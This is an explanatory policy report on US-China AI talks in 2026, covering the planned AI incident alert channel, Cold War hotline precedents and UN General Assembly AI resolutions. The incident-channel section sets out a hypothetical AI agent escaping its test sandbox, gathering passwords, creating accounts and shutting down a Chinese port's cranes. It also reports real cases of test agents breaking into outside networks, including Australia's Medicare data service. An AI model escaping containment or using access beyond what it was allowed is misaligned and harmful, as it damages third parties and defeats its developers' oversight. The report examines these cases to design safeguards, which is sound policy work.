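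Xi also used the phrase "risks and benefits" in the White House, and it suited both governments. The Trump administration could accept a dialogue on AI without appearing to endorse the warnings that Trump had just ridiculed. Beijing could use the word "benefits" to raise access to technology, since a Chinese official could reasonably argue that a country without chips gets fewer of AI's benefits. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended a narrower agenda partly to keep that argument out.

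#### The two names

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order. The Chinese foreign ministry was more careful about the new term than the White House. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that China "attaches importance to the U.S. position and respects the U.S. formulation". This did not commit China to using the term, and Chinese texts have continued to use "AI". The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean the same technology, but it could cause trouble if they ever had to define which systems an agreement covered.

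#### "By" or "in" November

The Chinese text requires a meeting between 1 and 30 November. The American text would also have allowed a meeting in October, and whether it allows one in late November depends on how one reads "by". Sputnik's Chinese report on the American fact sheet translated the phrase as "before November". A meeting in the first days of November would have satisfied almost any reading. The difference may be only a drafting slip, but it concerns the only deadline in either text.

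#### What "next" implies

Both governments announced a new dialogue but wrote of the "next" exchange, which implies that one had already taken place. That earlier exchange was most likely the New York meeting, which China's commerce ministry had called the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) supports this reading because it uses the term "next round", which fits meetings of officials better than a conversation between presidents.

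If the talks in New York were the first round of the dialogue, it began as part of the trade talks, led by trade negotiators. It is unclear from the founding texts whether it will stay there. Their passages on AI do not mention the 2024 Geneva meeting or the statement on nuclear weapons, so it is also unclear whether the new dialogue builds on anything from the Biden years.

The Chinese list also includes, outside the eight, an agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The list separates this memorandum from the AI incident channel, and neither government has explained which channel officials would use if an AI system caused a military incident.

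CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in New York on 10 November, at the sixtieth-anniversary gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that promotes contact between the two countries. The Treasury released the prepared text, which Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises. Most of it concerned trade. On AI, Bessent said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and he set out three things that Washington expected from it:

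- an exchange of best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release;
- an exchange of best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology";
- a direct channel through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

Only the channel appears in the September texts. The most concrete addition is the item on testing practices. Before a company releases a frontier model, its staff or outside testers may check whether the model can break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon or evade its developer's controls. The "practices" are the methods for such tests, including which tasks to set and how to tell when a model is underperforming. Two governments could compare methods without sharing a particular model's results. Bessent did not say whether they would compare methods or share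 results, or whether Chinese officials had agreed to either.

The phrase about human judgement is vaguer. It could refer to weapons, to AI agents working in companies, or more generally to who makes decisions as models become more capable. Xi's standard line that AI must stay under human control is just as broad, so officials could easily agree on the principle while having different uses in mind.

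Bessent also told the audience that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. He said their interests "will not always coincide" and their approaches would not always converge. According to The Straits Times, he spoke of reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". The warning may have been aimed partly at domestic critics who thought Trump was too close to Xi. It also reflected US policy, which was to offer to share safety methods while trying to keep the country's lead.

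### What the Chinese texts leave out

Chinese state media reported the speech selectively. Xinhua's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) includes Bessent's words about shared risks and preventing misunderstandings, but omits the testing of models, human judgement, the incident channel and his warning about diverging interests. In the report, the two countries are "currently establishing" the dialogue, whereas Bessent described it as already begun.

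The Chinese list of September outcomes does not mention testing either. Chinese officials may prefer not to announce work before it starts, and a Xinhua report on a gala dinner is not a statement of policy. Still, by not publishing anything about testing, Beijing loses nothing if the plan later fails and remains free to ask for something in return.

Both sides left things out. The American founding text has no counterpart to Xi's remark about not guarding against each other, which was the closest he came in Washington to complaining about export controls.

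### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". In the same account, Trump spoke about Taiwan and the stability of relations, but not about AI.

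The Xinhua report does not mention the US–China AI Dialogue, the incident channel or the exchange due that month. The presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The report does not list the plan's contents, which could include AI.

American officials made larger claims about the meeting. Bessent reported an agreement on human involvement in military decisions. Trump said that he and Xi agreed that having guardrails for AI was good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In September, Trump had been reluctant to add any. But the reported remark does not define guardrails, which could mean compulsory testing before release, a ban on certain military uses, or a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make explosives. The two leaders could agree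 that guardrails are good without agreeing on any of these measures, and Trump said at the same summit that he opposed global regulation.

#### The declaration with Putin

The same day, the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, joined Trump and Xi for an unprecedented three-way meeting at a lakeside villa in Shenzhen. They issued what Reuters called a symbolic "peace declaration". Their governments reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without a timetable. They also supported reform of the UN, greater supplies of fuel and the immunity of state officials in international courts. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

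Reuters does not list AI among the declaration's subjects, so it was at most a marginal part of the text. The promised dialogue on nuclear risks could still matter for AI. Russia had resisted language on human control of nuclear weapons in multilateral bodies, and a three-way dialogue would give American and Chinese officials an obvious place to raise with Russia the principle that Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima. There is no sign that either government plans to do so. China has also long refused three-way talks on reducing nuclear arsenals, because its own is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

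### The November exchange and the Miami summit

The two governments promised an exchange for November, but it is unclear whether it took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due. By early December there seemed to be no public report of a separate session, so its level and any result are unknown.

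Officials may have counted conversations around the Shenzhen summit as the exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue, and he planned to travel there with Trump. Officials may also have met without announcing it, or missed the date. A few weeks without an announcement is weak evidence that they missed it, since governments sometimes publicise talks late. If they did, the two governments missed the only deadline they had set themselves. The second round of AI talks promised in 2024 for "an appropriate time" had no set date and never happened.

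The next opportunity is the G20 summit that the United States is hosting in Miami in mid-December. In September the two presidents said they intended to attend each other's summits, and Bessent described Miami as their fourth meeting of the year. Accounts of his speech mention no AI plans for the meeting, and neither government appears to have announced any. The presidents will also need time for trade. Sedensky (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*, reported that the trade truce was due to expire in January.

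### Advantages and costs of a Treasury lead

The strongest argument for leaving the dialogue with Bessent is his access to Trump. In 2024, the officials who met in Geneva achieved little, while Sullivan and Wang Yi, who could speak for their presidents, probably negotiated most of the nuclear statement. Bessent and He are in a similar position. They prepare the summits, so what they settle can go straight into the presidents' announcements. The incident channel went from the New York talks into the two lists of outcomes within days.

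The trade talks also give officials a reason to keep meeting. After Geneva, neither government was in a hurry to schedule another session on AI alone. Bessent and He Lifeng have to meet anyway about tariffs, soybeans and rare earths, and can easily add AI to the agenda.

Including AI in the trade consultations could also help keep export controls out of the AI talks. In Geneva, Chinese officials used a meeting on AI risk to complain about chip export controls, perhaps because they saw few better occasions. In the trade consultations, He Lifeng can raise the controls in the trade sessions and leave the AI session for other matters. This works only if AI has a separate session, and public accounts of the New York talks do not show whether it did.

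The Treasury is weaker on technical staff. Its expertise is in finance and sanctions, whereas the US government's main team for testing AI models is in the Commerce Department. Moving the dialogue to another department alone would not solve the problem if, as Asia Society argues, neither government has an institution that combines technical, security and diplomatic capacity. But comparing ways of testing for dangerous capabilities, unlike agreeing on a telephone line, would require people who have run such tests.

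Bessent's authority over AI policy at home is also limited. On 25 September, as the Washington summit was ending, Trump announced that he would not make Bessent his "AI czar", or chief coordinator of AI policy, because he wanted him to stay at the Treasury, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). Trump planned to appoint a separate AI adviser, who may want a say in the talks with China. Bessent could end up promising exchanges on testing that another official controls.

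The more serious danger is that one side will offer or withhold cooperation on AI safety to gain an advantage elsewhere. He Lifeng, for example, might offer Chinese cooperation on incident reports in return for easier access to American chips. Bessent could refuse, as the Biden administration refused "chips for safety", but Beijing might then delay the reports until it got a better offer. And if the truce collapsed in January and China suspended every meeting under the trade mechanism, the AI talks would stop too, even though neither country's view of AI risk had changed.

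Some trade concessions still work after being withdrawn and reinstated. If a government restores a tariff during a quarrel and later cuts it again, goods will start to move once more. But the value of a channel for AI incidents depends on people answering it during a crisis. If officials stop using it whenever relations sour, it will be unavailable when a misunderstanding is most likely.

MacCarthy and Schonander's advice to keep export controls out of the AI dialogue is difficult to follow now because the officials in that dialogue also negotiate over trade restrictions. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Greer pressed He in a video call to carry out China's past commitments on farm purchases and rare earths. According to Sedensky, Xinhua reported that the Chinese side raised concerns about American trade restrictions in the same call. The two governments could reduce this problem by keeping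 Bessent and He as sponsors of the AI dialogue and having a standing group of specialists do the work under them and continue meeting when trade talks stall. Neither government has announced such a group.

Trade pressure has not visibly stopped the AI talks so far. Washington tightened its chip rules on 16 November, and three days later Xi still called for closer communication on AI safety. If the November exchange did not take place, the chip rules would be an obvious possible cause, but no public evidence yet links the two.

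## How an AI incident channel would work

The AI incident channel is meant to keep either government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack by the other. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals understand each other's behaviour. It does not limit either side's technology, and it has no enforcement or verification. A government will therefore send a warning only if it expects to gain more from doing so than from keeping quiet.

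The two governments were still developing the channel on 12 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). They have published very little about its design.

| Part of the channel | Made public | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | "Serious" incidents involving either country's models | Any definition, threshold or example |
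| Who detects it | Nothing | Whether companies must tell their government, and how fast |
| Who decides to notify | Either government may, and should do so promptly | Which official has the authority |
| What the message contains | Nothing | Its format and the minimum facts |
| Who receives it | Nothing | The agency, and whether someone is on duty at night |
| What the receiver does | Nothing | Whether it must acknowledge, answer or wait before responding |
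| What stays confidential | Nothing | Who else may see a notice, and when |

### A test agent reaches a Chinese port

Suppose an American company is testing how well a new AI agent can break into computer networks. Engineers run it inside a copy of an office network that is meant to be sealed, and instruct it to obtain a certain file. But someone has left an internet connection open. The agent finds it, searches outside for passwords that might help, and ends up on the servers that schedule cargo at a Chinese port. It creates new accounts there and overloads the system, which stops the port's cranes.

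Much of this has already happened, though not in China. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during routine internal tests (Biddle 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). The port case would be worst if the agent strayed from a civilian network into a military one. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, warns that an attack on military or nuclear command systems might lead to nuclear escalation. Al-Sayed also notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests the US might respond with nuclear weapons to some non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks.

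### What counts as an incident

American officials have described the threshold in two ways. Before the September summit, they proposed a system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). In November, Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models. The crane stoppage is certainly serious, but officials could argue for days about whether it threatens China's national security.

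The most developed outside proposal is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, researchers at the AI policy think tank IAPS. It defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. It excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. It would also exclude attacks that one side attributes to the other, which belong in other channels.

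The port case probably meets this definition. It would not if the agent had only copied some files from the port's servers and left. But Chinese investigators who found the traces could not know that the intruder wanted nothing more, and military hackers also copy files when preparing an attack. A threshold based on damage therefore excludes some of the events that a rival could most easily misread.

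It also excludes errors that stay inside one government. Biddle cites a CNN report that in spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report that wrongly indicated a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. This may be the closest AI has come to causing a clash between the two countries, but no model had escaped and nothing had happened to China. It seems very unlikely that an American official would report the error to Beijing.

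### Who detects it: the Medicare delay

In the port case, the first people to notice are probably Chinese. The company may see only that its agent took longer than usual. American officials have nothing to report until someone at the company reads the logs and calls Washington.

Al-Sayed sees this as the main difficulty in copying Cold War arrangements. The US government owned the missiles whose launches it reported to the Soviet Union. But private companies develop frontier models, the government regulates them lightly, and some recent intrusions became known months later, and only because the companies reported them.

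One of those delays involved the Australian government. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which holds data on Australia's public health insurance. The government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached records tied to individual patients. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

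Australia is a close American ally, and officials in the two capitals can reach each other at any hour. A special line between them would have helped only if American officials had known about the breach, which required OpenAI to notice it and report it to them. With a similar delay in the port case, Chinese investigators would have all summer to trace the intrusion to American servers and draw their own conclusions, and an American notice would look like an excuse by September.

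Letting each side also ask questions through the channel would partly make up for slow detection. A Chinese duty officer could ask whether an American test had gone wrong, and American officials could then call the few companies whose agents are capable of causing such an incident. Karson and Koh suggest giving this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing team, because it already has agreements with the leading American developers to test models before release.

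### Who sends and receives the warning

Someone then has to decide, on incomplete information, to send a notice, perhaps against the advice of the company's lawyers. The more approvals this takes, the later the notice arrives. In Washington, responsibility for AI security is split among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. China's foreign ministry has placed AI in its arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*).

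Experts disagree on whether the military or civilian agencies should run the line. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang worries that an incident could escalate quickly if one country's defensive AI responded automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistook the response for an attack and retaliated. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because governments tend to cut military contacts first when relations sour. They suggest connecting the State Department and CAISI with China's foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator. Neither proposal would have the US Treasury run the line, although the Treasury negotiated it.

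For the port, a civilian line seems better, since a company caused the problem and civilian engineers will have to fix it. But if China's armed forces are deciding whether to strike back, the foreign ministry has to get the warning to them within minutes. So the civilian host on each side would still need a direct connection to its own military.

### What the message contains, and why anyone would believe it

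According to Baptista and Chen, a hotline would let one government tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The third option might be the most useful, because a government often doesn't know in the first hour what happened. Karson and Koh would restrict notices to technical facts and have both sides agree on a template beforehand.

A first notice about the port might state that an agent under test at an American company had entered the network at a given time, that no government agency had directed it, that the company had shut it down, and that more information would follow in six hours. If the notice arrives before the Chinese military has settled on an explanation, it can prevent a misreading by giving investigators an innocent explanation they might not have considered and commanders a reason to wait while investigators check it.

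Chinese officials might not believe that the intrusion was an accident, because a government that had attacked the port on purpose would also call it one. The sender can make the claim more credible by including the addresses the agent used, the accounts it created and the weakness it exploited, all of which an attacker would want to hide. Chinese engineers could compare these details with their own records and use them to remove the agent. The notice would be even more credible if it arrived before they had found the intrusion, because an attacker would be unlikely to reveal itself.

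Each side could also exploit the channel:

- The sender could disguise a real operation as an accident, and the receiver might hold back its defences while the attack continued.
- The receiver could study the technical details to learn what American models can do, or use the admission as leverage in trade talks.
- Either side could ask about every intrusion it finds. If Washington truthfully answers "not ours" nine times and declines to comment the tenth time, Beijing has probably learned of an American intelligence operation.

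The last problem is a good reason to let both governments leave questions unanswered and to follow Karson and Koh's rule that the line should not be used for attribution or intelligence exchange. The first problem is partly self-limiting, because a government that used the line to lie could not rely on it later when it had a real accident to explain.

### What stays confidential

Companies and governments will report more if notices stay secret. An American developer might fear lawsuits, and Beijing might not want its public to know how easily a foreign AI agent stopped a port. But secrecy also protects whoever was careless. Al-Sayed argues that a line between governments can sideline corporate accountability and hide the developer's failures. Delaying publication would reduce the conflict between encouraging reports and holding companies accountable. The governments could keep a notice secret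 while engineers contain the incident, and the developer could publish its own account some weeks later. The port's owners would need the technical details at once, whatever the governments agreed about publicity.

### What made the Cold War arrangements work

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after finding ordinary diplomatic messages too slow during the Cuban missile crisis. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recalls that the Soviet ambassador had to give urgent telegrams to a messenger and hope that he went straight to the telegraph office. The "red telephone" was a text link, which left time to translate and think. CeSIA's *Téléphone rouge* describes the first message from Washington as a typing exercise about a quick brown fox. Technicians tested the line regularly and repaired it after a Finnish farmer and later a Danish trawler accidentally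 cut the cable.

The hotline's use in the Six-Day War of June 1967 resembles the port case. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the area only to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. They could check the message by watching where the aircraft went.

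The 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. It also required advance notice of certain missile launches. Ruhl proposes a similar agreement for AI, possibly with notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. Notice of training runs would be a much bigger concession than notice of missile launches, because the other side could see a launch anyway, while a training run may be a company's most valuable secret.

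The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with American and Soviet warships and aircraft that harassed each other at close range. It set rules for manoeuvring and signalling, banned simulated attacks, and had naval officers meet every year to go over what had gone wrong. The meetings worked partly because both navies were at risk from collisions and their officers could discuss them as a professional matter. Ruhl notes that a US commission on AI and Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, have both taken the agreement as a model. The analogy is limited because both crews witness a near-collision, whereas most of the evidence about an escaped agent is on one company's computers.

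In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange short, formatted messages around the clock, mostly about arms control treaties. Al-Sayed thinks that just designing such messages for AI would make governments work out technical and organisational questions they have so far left open. Exchanging routine messages also lets staff learn the equipment and their counterparts' habits before an emergency. Karson and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges on the AI line for the same reason.

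### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. Chinese officials did not answer American calls on the hotline after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, according to Karson and Koh. The defence link went unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, Chinese officials again refused American calls. Even when both sides are willing to talk, a call on the defence link requires 48 hours' notice.

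China's silence on the telephone was partly a political protest, like its cancellation of several sets of military talks over Pelosi's visit. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University quoted by Baptista and Chen, gives a more bureaucratic reason. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which "may take days if not longer". An article in War on the Rocks concludes that Beijing rarely uses these links in crises, but that Washington is still right to pursue them. It cites 1950, when Beijing warned indirectly that it would enter the Korean War and Washington did not ask Beijing whether to take the warnings seriously.

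The defence link has reportedly worked at least once. In 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise American attack before the US presidential election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to reassure him that none was coming. He gave China information it badly wanted, and his counterpart did not have to explain or admit anything.

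If Freeman is right about Chinese officials, a text system like the 1987 centres would suit them better than a telephone for the AI channel. An officer who answers a telephone has to speak for the state, and without instructions it is safer not to pick up. With a written notice, the officer only has to receive it and pass it on. A text system would not help if Beijing switched it off in protest, and it would be less useful when the Americans urgently needed an answer.

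ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September 2026 to speed up work on military crisis communications. The list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives no date or contents for the promised memorandum. A useful memorandum would shorten the 48 hours and authorise duty officers to take a call before their leaders have agreed on a position. It could also cover cases poorly suited to a civilian channel. Ruhl imagines an American military drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military would want to tell Chinese commanders immediately that it had not ordered the drone's actions.

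### Whether the rules must come first

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants a notice and no common understanding of how to respond to one. As EconoTimes summarises the argument, this leaves room for one side to misread a technical event as an attack. A channel without criteria could make things worse. Suppose Washington thinks that only physical damage deserves a notice, while Beijing expects to hear about any intrusion. If Washington then says nothing about an agent that copied some files, Beijing may suspect concealment, whereas the same silence would have meant little before the channel existed.

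Karson and Koh agree that the two countries need a common classification of incidents, and acknowledge that neither has a mature system for reporting incidents at home. They would set up a voluntary line anyway, because it requires little of either country and waiting for those systems may take too long. Regular meetings could then produce the rules. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing group to write definitions and notification procedures and to review incidents afterwards. They model it on the maritime safety talks that the American and Chinese militaries began in 1998. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

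The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline eight years before they agreed on rules for accidents, which is a reason to start with the line. The US–China record is less encouraging, because the Chinese side lacked officials who were both authorised and willing to answer. A lack of rules does not explain the missed calls. The two militaries agreed on written procedures for crisis communications in 2015, and Chinese officials still refused calls in 2023. Everyone also understood that a bombed embassy or a mid-air collision was serious enough for a call.

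AI incidents need criteria for when to notify the other side, more than collisions do, because the other side may not know that anything has happened. The governments could still open the line with very few rules. Each capital would need someone on duty who can accept a notice without asking permission, and both sides would need to understand that sending one is not an admission of guilt. They could work out the threshold for sending a notice later, from real cases.

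In the Medicare case, the rule that would have mattered most is a domestic one requiring companies to tell their own government quickly when a model gets out. Washington does not need Beijing's consent for such a rule, but it might not want one. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A domestic reporting duty would not be global governance, but it would be regulation, and the administration has so far preferred to leave such matters to the companies.

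## What the UN General Assembly has agreed on AI

Between March 2024 and August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted four main texts on civilian AI, all without a vote. The United States led the first, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China led the second, on helping developing countries build the skills and infrastructure to use AI. Governments promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue in the third, the Global Digital Compact. The fourth, resolution 79/325, set out how the panel and the dialogue would work.

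In the Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Despite this growing interest, agreement became harder. Two months later, a Russian draft on AI split the membership three ways.

### How diplomats make a resolution

The government leading a draft collects co-sponsors during negotiations. These are governments that put their names to the text before the Assembly decides on it. Co-sponsoring shows support but adds no legal duty. China held four rounds of consultations on its 2024 text, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024).

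The Assembly's president asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to run the negotiation of resolution 79/325 as "co-facilitators". The resolution had no lead government. The calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) lists a first draft in March 2025, four revisions by mid-July and eight readings (sessions in which delegates work through a draft).

On 17 July the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put the fourth revision under a "silence procedure" until 1 p.m. the next day. This meant the text would count as agreed unless a delegation objected before the deadline, so a government that merely disliked a passage had to decide whether it was worth objecting to. At least one delegation almost certainly objected, because the Assembly adopted a different text more than five weeks later.

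The Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations to governments, but it has authority over the UN itself, including the UN's budget. Readers can therefore judge the force of a resolution's paragraph mostly from its first verb. Governments can ignore a paragraph that "encourages" or "calls upon" them to do something, but UN officials have to act when the Assembly "establishes" a body or "requests" a report from the Secretary-General.

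### The American and Chinese resolutions compared

The Assembly adopted the American-led resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, on 21 March 2024. It adopted the Chinese-led resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, on 1 July 2024.

| Subject | American-led, March 2024 | Chinese-led, July 2024 |
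|---|---|---|
| Safety | Seventeen recommendations, including testing before release, reporting of incidents and labels for AI-generated content | AI "should be safe, secure and trustworthy"; nothing on testing or reporting |
| Human rights | States should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | States must respect human rights; no call to stop using anything |
| Development | The stated purpose of safe AI; one long paragraph on help for developing countries | The main subject, with proposals for training, joint laboratories and more finance |
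| Access to technology | Transfer "on mutually agreed terms" | The same, plus "equal opportunities" for all states |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

**Safety.** When Ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield introduced the American text, she said that AI poses "existential, universal challenges", SC Magazine reported. The text is mostly about more familiar harms, such as discrimination, false information and breaches of privacy. It mentions accidents and malicious actors but not loss of control. The passages most relevant to frontier models encourage governments to have risks identified and tested before a system is released, and to let users and outsiders report faults and incidents afterwards. All of this applies only "where appropriate" and in line with each state's own priorities.

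The Chinese text borrows the American definition of trustworthy AI almost word for word, from "human-centric" through to respect for human rights and international law. It ends the definition just before the American phrase "privacy preserving" and does not mention privacy elsewhere.

**Human rights.** The strongest sentence in either resolution is in the American one, which calls on states to give up systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". This could in principle apply to some forms of mass surveillance, but the Assembly named no examples and asked nobody to judge which systems qualify. The Chinese resolution lists respect for human rights and the UN Charter as conditions of cooperation.

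Both resolutions begin their decisions with a promise to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides". The American text treats safety and development as one project, since poorer countries will benefit only from systems that work reliably. China's proposals are more practical and include training courses, joint research laboratories, and help with writing national AI strategies. Neither text specifies a sum of money for this work.

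**Access to technology.** "Mutually agreed terms" means a company or government doesn't have to hand over anything it doesn't want to, so both texts give developing countries equally little on this point. China went further by calling for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". That language can easily be read as a complaint about American chip controls, and the South China Morning Post reported its adoption as a diplomatic win for Beijing.

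But the phrase was already in the American resolution, in the middle of a long paragraph about the private sector. China gave it a separate paragraph and addressed it to "the international community", which includes governments. China also added a line expressing concern about "actions inconsistent with international law" that could hold back AI, but did not specify which actions. Washington could reasonably answer that its export controls are lawful.

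**Military uses.** The US-led resolution excludes military AI in its definition of the systems it covers, and the China-led resolution does so in a separate clause. Neither includes guidance on models that serve both civilian and military users, as most frontier models could. Excluding military AI made agreement easier, but it also means the resolutions don't address the danger of one army misreading another's AI systems. The Assembly deals with weapons in separate resolutions.

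### Why each country signed the other's text

The American draft resolution had 55 co-sponsors when it was introduced on 11 March, and China was not among them. By its adoption ten days later it had 123, including China, according to Fortune (2024). In July, the United States was in turn among the more than 140 governments that co-sponsored the Chinese resolution.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said after the July session that a "fragmented approach" to AI would benefit nobody. That explains why the two governments might want their resolutions to look like parts of one effort, but the wording of the drafts suggests more specific reasons. The American draft gave developing countries, whose support China courts at the UN, much of what they wanted, and it let each government regulate AI in its own way. The Chinese draft reaffirmed the American resolution, used its vocabulary and protected intellectual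 property.

If they had stayed out, Washington would also have had to explain to most of the developing world why it opposed help with AI skills, and Beijing why it opposed safe AI. Signing had almost no downside because neither resolution obliged them to do anything. The Geneva talks took place between the two adoptions and achieved much less, probably in part because officials there discussed the subjects that both resolutions avoided.

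### From the advisory body's report to the Global Digital Compact

While the two governments were gathering co-sponsors, a group of experts was working on a more ambitious plan. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, and in both resolutions the General Assembly looked forward to its final report. The body published an interim report in December 2023, so diplomats knew the general direction in advance. The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024, days before governments adopted the Global Digital Compact at a UN summit in New York.

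The report contained seven main proposals, and the Compact took them up very unevenly.

| The advisory body's proposal | What governments agreed |
|---|---|
| An international scientific panel | A panel, with details to follow |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | A dialogue, which resolution 79/325 later made annual |
| An exchange for AI standards | A call on standards organisations to work together |
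| A network of centres for building skills | Partnerships and use of existing UN programmes |
| A global fund for AI | A request for options for voluntary financing |
| A global framework for AI data | A working group on data governance in general |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | An office for digital technology in general |

The proposals for the panel and the dialogue changed the least. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the experts modelled the panel on existing bodies that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and wanted the dialogue to work towards a multilateral framework for governing AI. The proposals that needed new money or a permanent AI staff were scaled back the most. The advisory body had stopped short of recommending an international agency with powers to monitor AI or enforce rules, so governments did not have to reject one.

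The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad statement on international cooperation that the Assembly adopted as resolution 79/1 on 22 September 2024. It has no more legal force than the other texts. Diplomats had to meet again to decide who would sit on the panel and what the dialogue was for.

### How resolution 79/325 lost its ambitions

The negotiation took from January to August 2025. Much of the argument was about how much influence governments should have over the panel's scientists. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and a larger part in nominating its members. He says richer countries "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

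Both positions had merit. Governments are more likely to use findings from a body they feel is their own, but they can also suppress findings they dislike. Oweke says that in the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summaries, getting reports approved has become increasingly difficult.

The facilitators tried several compromises. *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), by CADE, a project that tracks digital policy, describes a two-tier panel in which 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General would control the reports and 40 advisers elected by the Assembly would contribute to them. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that in May the facilitators replaced this with a single panel of 40 and a new "Plenary on AI". The plenary, a standing body of the Assembly, would meet twice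 a year, discuss the panel's work and help select its members.

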